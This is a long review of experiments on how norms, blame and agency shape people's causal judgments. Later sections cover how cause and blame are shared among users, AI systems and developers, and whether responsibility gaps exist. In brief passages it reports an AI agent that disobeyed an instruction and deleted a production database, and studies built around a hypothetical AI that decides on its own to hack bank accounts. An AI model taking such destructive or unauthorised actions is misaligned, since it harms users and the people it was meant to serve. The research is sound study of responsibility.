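Participants' ratings of blame could explain the effect of norms on their causal judgments. In the combined data from the first two stories, the effect of a broken rule on causal ratings was no longer statistically significant once Güver and Kneer took blame into account. Alicke's model predicts this, but the finding is weaker support for the model than it seems. The same people rated cause and blame minutes apart, and the results would look much the same if the causal judgment had produced the blame, or if both questions had measured a single judgment of responsibility.

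A defender of Sytsma could also object that the silly rules are not entirely silly. Mark promised to wear the cap, and by breaking his promise he may have cost everyone the record. A man who shoots without safety glasses may seem careless with guns as well. Sytsma found this kind of inference in Alicke's study, and Güver and Kneer did not ask about general carelessness. But a badly tied knot gives less reason for such an inference. Besides, participants who thought the inference was sound should have still made it when they saw two versions together, and most did not.

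Hitchcock and Knobe's account also has trouble explaining the results, because the powder would have caught fire whether or not Mark was wearing a cap. Güver and Kneer call this part of their evidence preliminary, since they never asked participants whether obeying the rule would have made the harm less likely. Obeying some of the rules might have, because the shooting range forbids shooting without glasses and gloves, for example, and Mark could have obeyed by not shooting. A similar point explains the effect of the rule about answering the phone in the study by Reuter and colleagues. If Zoe had obeyed it, she would not have logged in and no email would have gone out. This defence of Hitchcock and Knobe doesn't work for the cap rule, because Mark could have worn a cap while smoking.

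The results do not wholly favour Alicke either. About two thirds of the people who compared the festival stories still thought that the man who ignored the smoking ban was more of a cause than the man who smoked where there was no ban. If the norm effect were only a bias, the comparison should have removed it here as well. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases persist even when people compare the cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) found that people choose differently between the same options when these are described in lives saved rather than lives lost, even after seeing the inconsistency. The norm effect may be such a bias, but this explanation weakens the test. If an effect that disappears on comparison is a bias, and one that persists may also be a bias, no result could count against Alicke.

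Samland and Waldmann can easily explain why pointless rules affect causal judgments, since someone irritated by Mark may well interpret a causal question as one about accountability. The smoking ban is harder for them to explain, because participants answered one causal question for both men, on two scales placed one above the other. The accountability explanation would require participants to have interpreted the same words differently for each man.

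Showing people two nearly identical stories side by side suggests that the researchers are interested in the difference, so some participants may have given equal ratings to seem fair. But the comparison also reduced the effect of relevant rules, by about a third in the festival story and by more than half in the other. Part of the ordinary norm effect may therefore be bias too, even when the rule plainly matters.

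### Parts that fail

Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people two stories in which something breaks a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. In one, a patient can have a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor sign for it. The doctor signs although hospital policy forbids this use of the drug, and the patient recovers. People agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9 out of 7) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5). If they had wanted to think badly of the doctor, they should have been less willing to credit him with the recovery.

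The other story, which has no people in it, is an earlier version of the two-wire story that Gill and colleagues used, with a short circuit instead of a buzz. Average agreement that the wire caused the short circuit was 4.9 for the misplaced red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern. Hitchcock and Knobe took this as a sign that people were not confusing causation with blame, since philosophers should be good at telling them apart.

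They assumed that nobody would blame a wire. Sytsma (2021), in *Crossed Wires*, tested this in six studies with 1,492 participants, who tended to say that the misplaced wire was responsible for the short circuit and to blame for it. The norm effect appeared in those answers just as it did in the causal ones. Sytsma thinks that people use "responsible" and "blame" here in a sense that involves norms but isn't specifically moral, as a mechanic might blame a gasket. If that is right, the machine case doesn't count against his explanation. It remains a problem for Alicke, whose model requires people to feel some hostility towards whatever they blame.

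Samland and Waldmann also had evidence for their view from judgments about objects. In their story, a garden owner wants both of his gardeners to use only one particular fertiliser. One of them, Benni, uses another, and the plants in both men's care dry up. Benni's disobedience made people more likely to name him as the cause when they were asked about the gardeners, but it didn't make them more likely to name his fertiliser when they were asked about the chemicals. If breaking the rule had changed how people understood what happened to the plants, his fertiliser should have seemed more of a cause too.

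Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, replied that people may imagine Benni behaving differently without imagining anything different about the fertiliser. They repeated the experiment, but first asked participants which alternatives were worth considering. The answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgments. They then looked for a norm that would apply to an object but not to its user. In their scenario, Professor Smith pulls the red lever of a vending machine and an assistant pulls the black one. Each gets a pencil, and later a student who needs one for a test finds none left. In one version, professors may not take pencils. In another, they may take them, but the red lever is meant to dispense erasers and has dropped a broken pencil along with an eraser.

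When Smith broke the rule, people tended to pick him over the assistant but didn't pick the red lever over the black one. When the red lever malfunctioned, they tended to pick it and did not single out Smith. Participants knew the lever often malfunctioned, so they weren't just choosing the rarer event. Samland and Waldmann's explanation doesn't predict that people would pick the lever, because a lever cannot be held accountable. Kominsky and Phillips developed the argument in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019).

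Phillips and Kominsky's last experiment used a version of the story in which nobody broke a rule and both levers worked. Some participants first had to describe a way in which Smith might not have taken a pencil. Their average agreement that Smith caused the problem was 33 out of 100, compared with 18 among people who had only summarised the story. Thinking about how the lever might have worked differently raised its rating from 9 to 20. So imagining an alternative can make something seem more of a cause without any wrongdoing or blame, though even the higher ratings were well on the "disagree" side of the scale.

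In *Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects*, Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips compared causal judgments about things that seem alive and things that don't. Participants watched animations in which one ball struck another on a billiard table. In some, the first ball rolled like an ordinary ball, and in others it steered as if it had a goal, but the collision was identical. People rated the steering ball as far more alive (87 out of 100, compared with 34) but did not rate it as more of a cause.

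Giving an object a duty did change participants' causal ratings. In a later animation, a ball rolls towards a tower of blocks, a second ball hits it from behind, and the tower falls. Participants rated the second ball as much more of a cause when they had learned that its job was to protect the tower than when both balls were lifeless, even though the first ball was already heading for the tower. A guard that did its job would have stopped the first ball, so the natural alternative to the guard's behaviour is one in which the tower stands.

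In a third version, the second ball had built the tower and wanted to protect it, but had no duty to anyone else. Participants judged it no more of a cause than a lifeless ball. Yet a separate group found the builder's movement about as surprising as the guard's, and agreed about as strongly that the tower would have stood if the ball had moved differently. If only surprise and imagined alternatives mattered, the builder's causal rating should have risen too. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that people took the builder's collision for an accident.

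 It is a reasonable one, and it would rescue their account, but accidents also lessen responsibility, so Sytsma could say the same.

None of the four explanations covers all of this evidence. The norm effect probably comes from several processes, only some of which are biases. When a broken rule has nothing to do with the harm, most people reject its influence on their judgment once they notice it, so "bias" is a fair word. The case for bias is much weaker when the rule is relevant to the harm, because people largely stand by their judgment, and when a part has failed, because people have no obvious reason to resent a part.

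### An agent that both disobeys and malfunctions

The PocketOS agent disobeyed an instruction, as an employee might, and failed to work as intended, as a lever might. Both descriptions make the deletion abnormal, so the choice between them hardly matters if people judge causes by imagining normal alternatives. The agent's reply to Crane may have made the deletion seem more abnormal, because it listed what the agent had failed to do. The list gave readers alternatives to consider, much as Phillips and Kominsky asked their participants to think of some.

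By Hitchcock and Knobe's reasoning, naming the agent as the cause is a mistake when it directs people to a poor remedy. The misplaced wire is both abnormal and easy to fix. Crane could not repair the model, but he could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Hitchcock and Knobe mention a related proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who would treat as the cause whoever could have avoided the harm at the least cost. Their own criteria do not include cost, so the two approaches may well differ on which party caused the harm when an agent makes a mistake.

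In Alicke's model, people's causal judgments depend partly on whom they want to blame. People who are angry with the agent will exaggerate its contribution. People who think blaming software is pointless may look for a person to blame instead, and exaggerate what Crane or Cursor's engineers contributed. Alicke would call both judgments errors, even where the blame is deserved, because deserving blame doesn't increase how much someone contributed to an outcome.

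If Sytsma is right, "the AI caused it" can be as correct as "the red wire is to blame", and someone who says it need not believe that the agent has a mind or deserves punishment. The judgment would be an error if it rested on something irrelevant. For example, if the agent had also ignored an instruction to use British spelling in its comments, readers who were more inclined to say it caused the deletion for that reason would be misapplying the word "cause". Güver and Kneer's results suggest that some readers would do this.

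Samland and Waldmann see a risk that people answer different questions when they rate causes. Two readers could agree on every fact about the deletion, yet one might rate the agent 6 out of 7 because its command wiped the volume, while the other might rate it 2 because software can't be held accountable. Neither would be wrong about causation. Researchers could check for this by asking separately what made a difference and who should be held accountable. They could also describe the same deletion to some participants as disobedience and to others as a malfunction. If the malfunction raised the agent's causal rating as much as the disobedience did, people could not have been thinking mainly about accountability.

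## How do people divide cause and blame among user, agent and developer?

In the experiments described so far, people judged other people, wires and levers. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to judge an AI agent and the humans around it. In their story, a powerful AI used by millions of people hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Investigators trace the breach to a user, Henry Brown, who had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" without mentioning the bank or suggesting a crime. The AI had considered various options and decided by itself that hacking was the best.

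Fifty people rated Henry (the user) and the AI on scales from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 80.4 for cause and 78.4 for blame, and Henry averaged 42.2 and 45. Participants also thought the AI was better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1). They rated the likelihood of the losses at 16.1 without the AI's contribution and 38.3 without Henry's. The second figure is surprisingly high, since Henry's request started everything. Perhaps participants assumed that another user would eventually have made a similar request.

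### Who chose the crime

The AI in this story is closer to the losses than Henry is, and it also breaks the law and forms the plan. Any of these might explain its higher ratings, and the basic story can't separate them. Earlier research on causal chains found that people tend to see an event near the outcome as more of a cause than one further back (a proximity effect). Norm violations, intention and foresight also raise causal ratings.

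Participants' written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability most often (26%), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%). But people can't always accurately report what influenced their judgments. The story's wording may also have influenced participants, because they read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" and so did not have to work out how much freedom it had.

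For their next study, Carro and Lagnado wrote three versions of the scenario and gave each to a little over 50 people. In the first, Henry is a malicious user who tells the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at Zonda. In the second, he asks only for money, as before. In the third, he makes no request and only tells the AI about his political ideas and his plan to raise funds for a campaign. The AI, which has come to value influence over society, then decides to acquire money and hacks the bank.

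| What Henry did | Henry, cause | AI, cause | Henry, blame | AI, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Asked for money | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Talked about his campaign | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When Henry ordered the hacking, people rated him as more of a cause than the AI, even though the AI still broke into the accounts. Proximity to the harm therefore can't fully explain their ratings.

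Carro and Lagnado think the difference lies in autonomy, by which they mean freedom from outside control and the ability to set one's own goals and choose one's own means. On this view, people treat an obedient AI as a mechanism that passes the user's influence on to the outcome. If the AI has discretion, the connection between the user's words and the outcome is weaker. Suppose an AI carries out 95 in 100 orders to hack a bank, but only one in 10,000 requests for quick money leads it to hack one. Giving the order makes the harm almost certain, while asking for money hardly raises the risk. (These numbers are invented.)

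However, the two versions differ in more than the AI's freedom. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, he also breaks the law and intends the losses. His violation could have lowered the AI's rating through causal superseding, even if participants did not consider autonomy.

Autonomy also does not explain why the AI's ratings were no higher when it chose the goal as well as the means. The small groups could have hidden a modest difference, but the averages barely changed. Perhaps participants cared about who chose the crime, which was the AI in both versions. More surprisingly, Henry's ratings did not fall. He had only talked to an AI about politics, yet people still gave him 48.0 for cause and 49.4 for blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people treat a human as a substantial cause if they think he had even slight control over the AI.

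### A person in the AI's place

Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, studied a chain with a human at each step. Ninety people in the UK read about a killing loosely based on an English court case. Adam contacts Ben online, meets him and gives him detailed instructions for an attack on Veronica. Ben carries out the attack and kills her. People rated Ben as more of a cause than Adam (89.9 against 75.0) and as more to blame (91.0 against 83.4).

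Carro and Lagnado contrast this with their own result. When both parties were human, people rated the one who carried out the crime higher, but when an AI carried it out, they rated the human who ordered it higher.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. In another study of 136 people, which makes a closer comparison, Cheung and colleagues varied whether each man meant Veronica to die. When Adam only wanted Ben to rough her up, people rated Adam 80.3 for cause and Ben 95.4. When Adam wanted her dead, the ratings were 88.9 and 91.8, which is not a reliable difference. Ben's own intention did not affect how people compared the two men.

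When Henry orders the hacking, he intends the crime, like the Adam who wanted Veronica dead, and his causal rating of 82.0 is not far from Adam's. The larger difference is between the attacker, Ben, at 91.8 and the AI at 62.2. This suggests that using an AI to commit a crime doesn't make someone more of a cause than using a hired attacker would. The comparison is rough, though, because one story is about a death and the other about stolen money.

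In their third study, Carro and Lagnado kept the bank scenario but had the AI instruct Henry, the human. When the AI told Henry to hack the accounts and he obeyed, people rated him 84.4 as a cause and the AI 56.3. When the AI told him only to make money quickly and he chose hacking himself, they rated him 92.7 and the AI 27.4. People rated a human who chose the crime higher than an AI that did the same, both for cause (92.7 against 79.5) and for blame (93.9 against 73.7). When one party ordered the crime and the other obeyed, the human's ratings were between 82 and 85 in either role, and the AI's were between 56 and 63.

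These figures suggest that people see an AI as less of a cause than a human who does the same thing. But the human and AI versions come from separate studies, so Carro and Lagnado did not assign people to them at random, and participants in the later study were about seven years older on average. The swapped story is also strange, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign and Henry could easily have ignored it. None of the five studies includes the most useful comparison, a version in which one person tells another to hack the bank.

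People sometimes hold the party that decides more responsible than the party that acts, even when no AI is involved. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020) asked 144 people to assign blame for a fictional version of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The company that made the decisions about installing a faulty rig received 78.8 out of 100 for blame, the company that installed it received 60.8, and the company that only owned it received 46.5. The deciding company had also failed to activate the rig's fail-safe, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of making the decisions.

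Gantman and colleagues also describe experiments about a food shortage that leads workers to attack a village. People held the government more responsible than the workers if it had caused the shortage to manipulate them. If the government had no such plan, people put more of the blame on the workers. The workers are human and could have refused to attack, so people can hold someone less responsible for an act without seeing that person as a tool.

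Other experiments also found that people assign responsibility to whoever comes early in a chain. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu showed people a toy that works if at least three of its five gears spin. People rated a gear that could turn other gears as more responsible for the toy working (8.43 out of 10) than a gear it could turn (7.15). In another of their experiments, club members voted on a proposal after some had received advice from a mentor. People rated the mentors 1.15 points more responsible than the members they advised, although each had only one vote. In four experiments reported in *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026), the 1,777 participants tended to trace a harm back through a series of human actions and blame the person who started it.

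So proximity does not reliably predict whom people will choose. Reuter and colleagues had already found that an earlier rule violation can outweigh the effect of the order of events, and the bank story shows that a deliberate command can too.

### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado next added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, Henry orders the hacking. The developer's own security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the company released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors. In the other, Henry asks only for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works unsupervised. The developer had not tested the AI enough, and experts say proper tests could have predicted the failure. About 80 people read each version.

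| | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Henry orders the hacking** | | | |
| Cause | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Blame | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Foreseeability | 71.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 |
| Likelihood of losses without this party | 58.8 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| **Henry asks for money** | | | |
| Cause | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Blame | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Foreseeability | 25.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Likelihood of losses without this party | 57.4 | 18.7 | 27.5 |

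The developer acted long before the hack, yet its causal rating was close to the highest in one version and the highest in the other. Its rating did not differ significantly from that of the other top-rated party in either version. When Henry asked only for money, people blamed the developer significantly more than the AI.

The developer's causal rating was about the same whether it had ignored its test results or failed to test properly. Participants did notice the difference, since they thought the company that had the results was much better able to foresee the harm. The ratings may have been similar because Henry committed a crime in the version where the company ignored its results, which made the company seem less of a cause. Testing whether people see a developer as more of a cause when it ignores a warning than when it fails to look for one would require keeping Henry's behaviour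 the same in both versions.

The bottom row for each version shows how far people's causal ratings can depart from their but-for judgments. When Henry ordered the hacking, participants gave him the highest average rating for cause, but they thought the losses would probably have happened without him. They thought the losses much less likely without the AI or the developer. In the earlier study, which had no developer, participants put the likelihood of losses without the criminal Henry at only 24.0. Once participants know that a company has released an AI that can plan attacks on banks, they can easily imagine another criminal using it, which made Henry seem replaceable without making him seem less of a cause.

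Adding the developer lowered Henry's ratings when he asked only for money. His causal rating fell from 50.9 in the study without a developer to 38.1, and his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 36.4. The AI's causal rating fell from 79.5 to 73.3, but this drop was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor affects only how people judge the other humans.

That conclusion is too strong. Their own analysis found no significant difference between the drop in Henry's causal rating and the drop in the AI's. The criminal Henry is also human, and his rating didn't fall when the developer appeared (it went from 82.0 to 85.7). Causal superseding is another possible explanation, since Gill and colleagues found that it affects rule-followers more than rule-breakers. Of all the users and AIs in these stories, the Henry who only wanted money comes closest to following the rules, and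 his rating fell the most.

It is also uncertain how much Henry's cause rating fell with a developer present. In the study without a developer, every version ended with Henry explaining in a legal proceeding that he wanted money for a political campaign, which gave him a motive and perhaps made him look like a defendant. Carro and Lagnado left this passage out when they added the developer. Their first study had also lacked it, and Henry's rating with the developer was only about four points below the 42.2 he received there. But unlike in the first study, he had left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his rating and may have hidden part of the developer's effect.

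### Describing the AI as two parts

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components: a language model that interprets Henry's instruction and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" that steals login details and transfers the money. Real agents are similar in that a model decides what to do and other software carries it out.

When Henry asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78.4 for cause, the language model 68.7 and Henry 25.0. Henry's cause rating had been 50.9 when the AI was a single system. His blame rating fell too, from 49.7 to 28.2. His request was the same in both studies, and the AI responded in much the same way. Leaving out the passage about his campaign may again explain some of the drop, but 25.0 is still well below his cause rating of 42.2 in the first study, which also lacked that passage.

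Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties, leaving less for Henry. They compare this with earlier findings that people hold each party less responsible when several actions would each have been enough to cause the harm. But here the model plans and the tool acts, so neither could replace the other, and participants thought the losses unlikely if either were missing. Spreading also doesn't explain why the Henry who ordered the hacking was held no less responsible when the AI had two parts (88.7, compared with 82.0 before).

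A longer causal chain might explain the drop better. Cheung and colleagues tested a version of their story in which Veronica survives the attack but later dies when her injured leg makes her fall down the stairs. The extra step lowered the causal ratings of both Adam and Ben, though the effect was only just significant. Splitting the AI likewise adds a step between Henry's request and the losses. If he intended the crime, people may see him as its cause no matter how many steps there are.

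Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone. The average for the two parts is about 73.5, and the tool's rating is almost the same as that of the undivided AI. People rated the tool as more of a cause than the model, though the difference was significant only when Henry had not ordered the hacking. They had also rated Ben above Adam, so proximity may count for more when both parties are of the same kind.

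All five studies use the same crime, bank and user, and all participants lived in the UK or the US and spoke English as a first language. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that the results may not generalise to other people or settings. The story also differs from the PocketOS case, in which Crane left a working token where an agent could read it. Henry has an ordinary account with an AI service and never gives the AI access to the bank. The AI breaks in without anyone's permission.

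### Is there a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that its makers and users can neither predict nor control, so they have a good excuse when it does harm. Blaming the machine also makes little sense. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do.

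Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a crash involving a partly automated car to illustrate what they call the culpability gap. The driver, the manufacturer, the software companies and the regulator all contributed to the crash, but each may have a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies can produce the same problem without AI, but that AI makes it worse. They distinguish this gap from three others. AI can also make it harder for people to explain their decisions to one another, harder for citizens to get explanations from public agencies, and easier for engineers and users to overlook their duty to prevent harm.

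Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still treated humans as causes even when the AI chose the crime. They describe the gap as the suggestion that those who deploy autonomous AI "may no longer be held responsible". This could mean that people will stop holding them responsible, or that holding them responsible would be wrong. The studies can test only the first claim, which is about what people will do. Matthias's argument is about what would be fair, so it could be correct even if everyone blamed Henry.

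Kneer and Christen (2024) separate these two questions in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They asked 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany about a military aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants held the general who sent the aircraft more responsible when an AI flew it than when a human did. Sceptics about responsibility gaps may see this as a welcome sign that people recognise a commander's duty to supervise. But someone who accepts Matthias's argument would worry that people, so keen to find a culprit, blame a human who doesn't deserve it.

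*Responsibility Gaps* defines a responsibility gap as a case in which people's firm intuitions call for more responsibility than leading moral theories can assign to anyone. A high blame rating for the developer would therefore supply one part of a gap, but philosophers would still have to ask whether the developer deserved that blame. The term is disputed, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues for replacing it with two more precise concepts.

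The results are mixed even as evidence about what people will do. Participants rated Henry's blame at 49.7 when the AI chose the crime and 86.7 when he ordered it. Much of that difference is reasonable, since asking for money is not a crime. But participants also heavily blamed the AI, which cannot compensate anyone. Kneer and Christen warn that blaming machines may let off humans who deserve blame, and that companies could encourage people to blame machines.

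The developer's high ratings are weaker evidence against a responsibility gap than they seem, because the company had done something wrong in both versions. Matthias was worried about harm that happens even though everyone involved took reasonable care. To test whether people see a gap in such cases, Carro and Lagnado would need a story in which the developer tests the AI thoroughly and Henry supervises it closely, but the AI still hacks the bank.

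## Are AI agents blamed by the same rules as people?

Carro and Lagnado's participants rated a human who chose to hack the bank higher than an AI that made the same choice, but the two stories came from separate studies. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) compared humans and machines within the same study. In three studies, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, people blamed agents that had broken a norm more than agents that hadn't, and this difference was no larger for humans than for machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

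If that is right, the norm effect and something like causal superseding apply to AI agents much as they do to people. Crane's critics would also have reduced the blame on the agent when they pointed out how careless he had been with the token. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that none exists, and several other teams have found one, with some finding that people blame machines less than humans and others that they blame them more.

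### Two drivers in one car

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked people in the US about stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver drives, while the other monitors and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine. In some stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the second takes over and swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second has made a mistake. In others, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to step in, so both have made mistakes.

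When only one driver made a mistake, the results looked like those of Meier and colleagues. On a 100-point scale that combined blame and cause, the driver who made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the one who didn't. Whether a driver was human changed the score by about two points, a difference the researchers did not consider reliable.

When both drivers made a mistake, people rated humans about 17 points higher than machines. The machine's rating depended on who else was in control:

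| Who was driving | Machine's rating, first study | Machine's rating, second study |
|---|---|---|
| A machine alone | not tested | 75.6 |
| A machine, with another machine monitoring | 68.0 | not tested |
| A machine, with a human monitoring | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| A human, with a machine monitoring | 53.4 | 48.5 |

In the first study, a human partner's mistake excused a machine in a way that a second machine's mistake did not, even though the first machine behaved identically in both cases. A user who approves an AI agent's destructive command without reading it is in a similar position to the monitoring driver. If people judge agents as they judged the cars, they will blame the agent somewhat less because the user approved the command.

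The size of this effect is uncertain. Awad and Levine later presented the story as a realistic newspaper article. Participants blamed the human more than the machine by 10.7 points out of 100 in a sample of 375 people, but by only 2.6 points in a sample of 2,000 chosen to represent the US population. They count the second result as a replication, and most demographic groups did blame the human more. They also warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers err, but a 2.6-point difference is weak support for that warning. The first two studies also date from 2017, when automated cars were new to nearly everyone.

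Other research on shared driving suggests the opposite. In a 2021 study of cars that drive themselves under human supervision, people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*.

### One driver and one mistake

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) used stories with one driver instead of two. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read several stories in which the driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was always human for some participants and always a machine for others. Some situations were simple, while others were complex and required quick calculation, or were novel, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

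People gave machines higher ratings than humans for both blame and cause when they made the same mistakes. They also assigned less blame in harder situations. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations. Franklin and colleagues had thought people might be harder on a machine in a complex situation but excuse it in a novel one, since machines cope badly with the unfamiliar.

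Participants in the second study thought a mistake was slightly more likely when a machine was driving (5.35 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.02 for a human), which counts against the idea that people are more disappointed when machines fail because they think of them as excellent drivers. Franklin and colleagues suggest instead that people hold machines to a higher standard than they expect them to meet. If "abnormal" in the norm effect only meant "rare", participants should have seen a machine's mistake as less abnormal than a human's, and so less of a cause. They seem instead to have been thinking about how a machine ought to drive.

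*The Blame Game* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues) found much the same in a study of 206 people and 18 traffic incidents, some of them near misses. Participants usually blamed the automated system more than a human driver for the same action and outcome.

These results can be reconciled with most of Awad and Levine's. People blame a machine more than they would a human when it crashes by itself, but less when it shares the driving with a careless human, because they can blame the human. The questions also differed. Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver, so participants who were annoyed with the manufacturer could show it only by giving the car a high rating. Awad and Levine found that people blamed a car and the company behind it to a similar degree. An AI agent running unattended overnight is closer to the machine that crashes by itself, while the same agent running with approval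 prompts is closer to the shared car, even if it makes the same mistake.

### The same conduct, but perhaps not the same duties

People may agree that breaking a rule deserves blame and still think humans and machines have different rules to follow. Bertram Malle and colleagues found this in experiments on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice the one person. They blamed humans much more for diverting the trolley than for doing nothing, but blamed robots almost as much for doing nothing as for diverting it.

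This finding hasn't held up everywhere. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave the trolley problem to 195 students. Participants blamed an AI program more than a railway worker (44.0 out of 100, compared with 31.6), whether or not the agent had diverted the trolley. In a second experiment, the only way to save five people was to push someone off a footbridge. This time participants judged the human and the AI alike, and their judgments depended on which choice the agent made. The researchers think that pushing a person to their death provokes such a strong emotional reaction that people don't consider who did it.

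In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 participants judged a story in which a human, a company or an AI-driven robot knowingly ran a risk of causing substantial harm, and the harm either occurred or didn't. This story is closer than a trolley problem to an AI agent deleting a database because it guessed instead of checking. In a trolley problem, both options are bad and people disagree about which is worse. Participants gave the human, the company and the robot fairly similar ratings for wrongness and blame, and were about as willing to call the robot reckless as the human. Most declined the option to say that the robot only "knew" about the risk in a manner of speaking.

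One difference was that participants blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer did not expect this effect. They guess that, once someone has been hurt, people sense that blaming the robot could let a responsible human escape blame. If they are right, studies of near misses will overstate how much people blame an AI after a real accident.

### When blame reaches the maker

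People can judge an AI the same way they would judge a human and still judge the people around it differently. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) gave 298 participants a story in which a clinician, Carol, refers a patient to a mental health service, and the patient harms herself a few hours after using it. For half of the participants, the service was a helpline, and the patient spoke to Ben, whom the founder, Alex, had trained. For the other half, it was BeBetter, an AI that Alex's company had developed. In different versions of the story, Ben or BeBetter was attentive, followed a script or was uncaring.

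Participants gave Ben and BeBetter similar ratings for cause and blame, whether or not they had been kind. The researchers had predicted that the AI would score higher. With about 50 people reading each version, the study could have missed a modest difference, but a large one is unlikely.

The ratings of the others depended heavily on who had talked to the patient. People blamed an uncaring Ben much more than Alex or Carol, but they didn't blame an uncaring BeBetter significantly more than either. Participants also thought that Alex could foresee what would happen better than a scripted or uncaring BeBetter could, but that an uncaring Ben could foresee it better than Alex. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people's lives".

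This may not be a bias. A company that builds an AI therapist controls what it says far more than a trainer controls what an employee says. Ben could have ignored his training and been kind. People also gave the developer high ratings in the bank story, but that company had released an unsafe or badly tested product. Because Alex did nothing so obviously wrong, the therapy story is better evidence that people look past an AI to its maker.

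McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) found a similar shift of blame away from users in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*. People blamed human drivers and soldiers more than those who had left the driving or fighting to a machine. As the human's involvement shrank, blame moved to others, such as manufacturers and their executives.

Users still get some of the blame. In Zhai, Wang and Liu's *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible for accidents because they expected the occupants to foresee what might happen, not because they thought the occupants had any control. Crane's claim that he didn't know what the token could do is therefore a better defence than his not being at the keyboard.

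### Blaming the AI for being there

Qiao and colleagues also found that participants gave higher cause and blame ratings overall when the therapist was an AI. Ben and BeBetter received similar ratings, so most of the increase probably came from Alex and Carol. Carol's part differed between the two versions only in what she recommended. Perhaps participants thought that sending a distressed patient to an AI was itself odd.

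An AI may attract blame without making a mistake, because its presence seems abnormal. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined crashes in which an automated car was not at fault. People still considered its maker more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary car in the same position. The automated car stood out to them, and they thought more about how it might have avoided the crash.

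Icard and colleagues' formula shows how this could work. Suppose a truck runs a red light and hits a car that has the right of way, and a person judging the car's part in the crash imagines the event 100 times. If the car drove itself and that still seems strange to them, they might imagine a human driver in 80 of those versions. If they think a human would have braked in time in half of those, the crash is avoided in 40. In the other 20 versions, the car drives itself, but the truck runs the light in only two. The automated car scores 0.42, because the 40 versions in which a human avoids the crash and the two in which the self-driving car is hit again count toward its score.

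Now suppose that the car had an ordinary human driver. Since nothing about this seems strange, the person imagines a different driver in only 10 versions, and the crash disappears in five. In the other 90, the truck runs the light nine times. The human-driven car scores 0.14. The two cars did the same thing, and the person was equally optimistic about what another driver could have done. The automated car scores three times as high only because people more readily imagine it replaced. (The numbers are invented, as before.)

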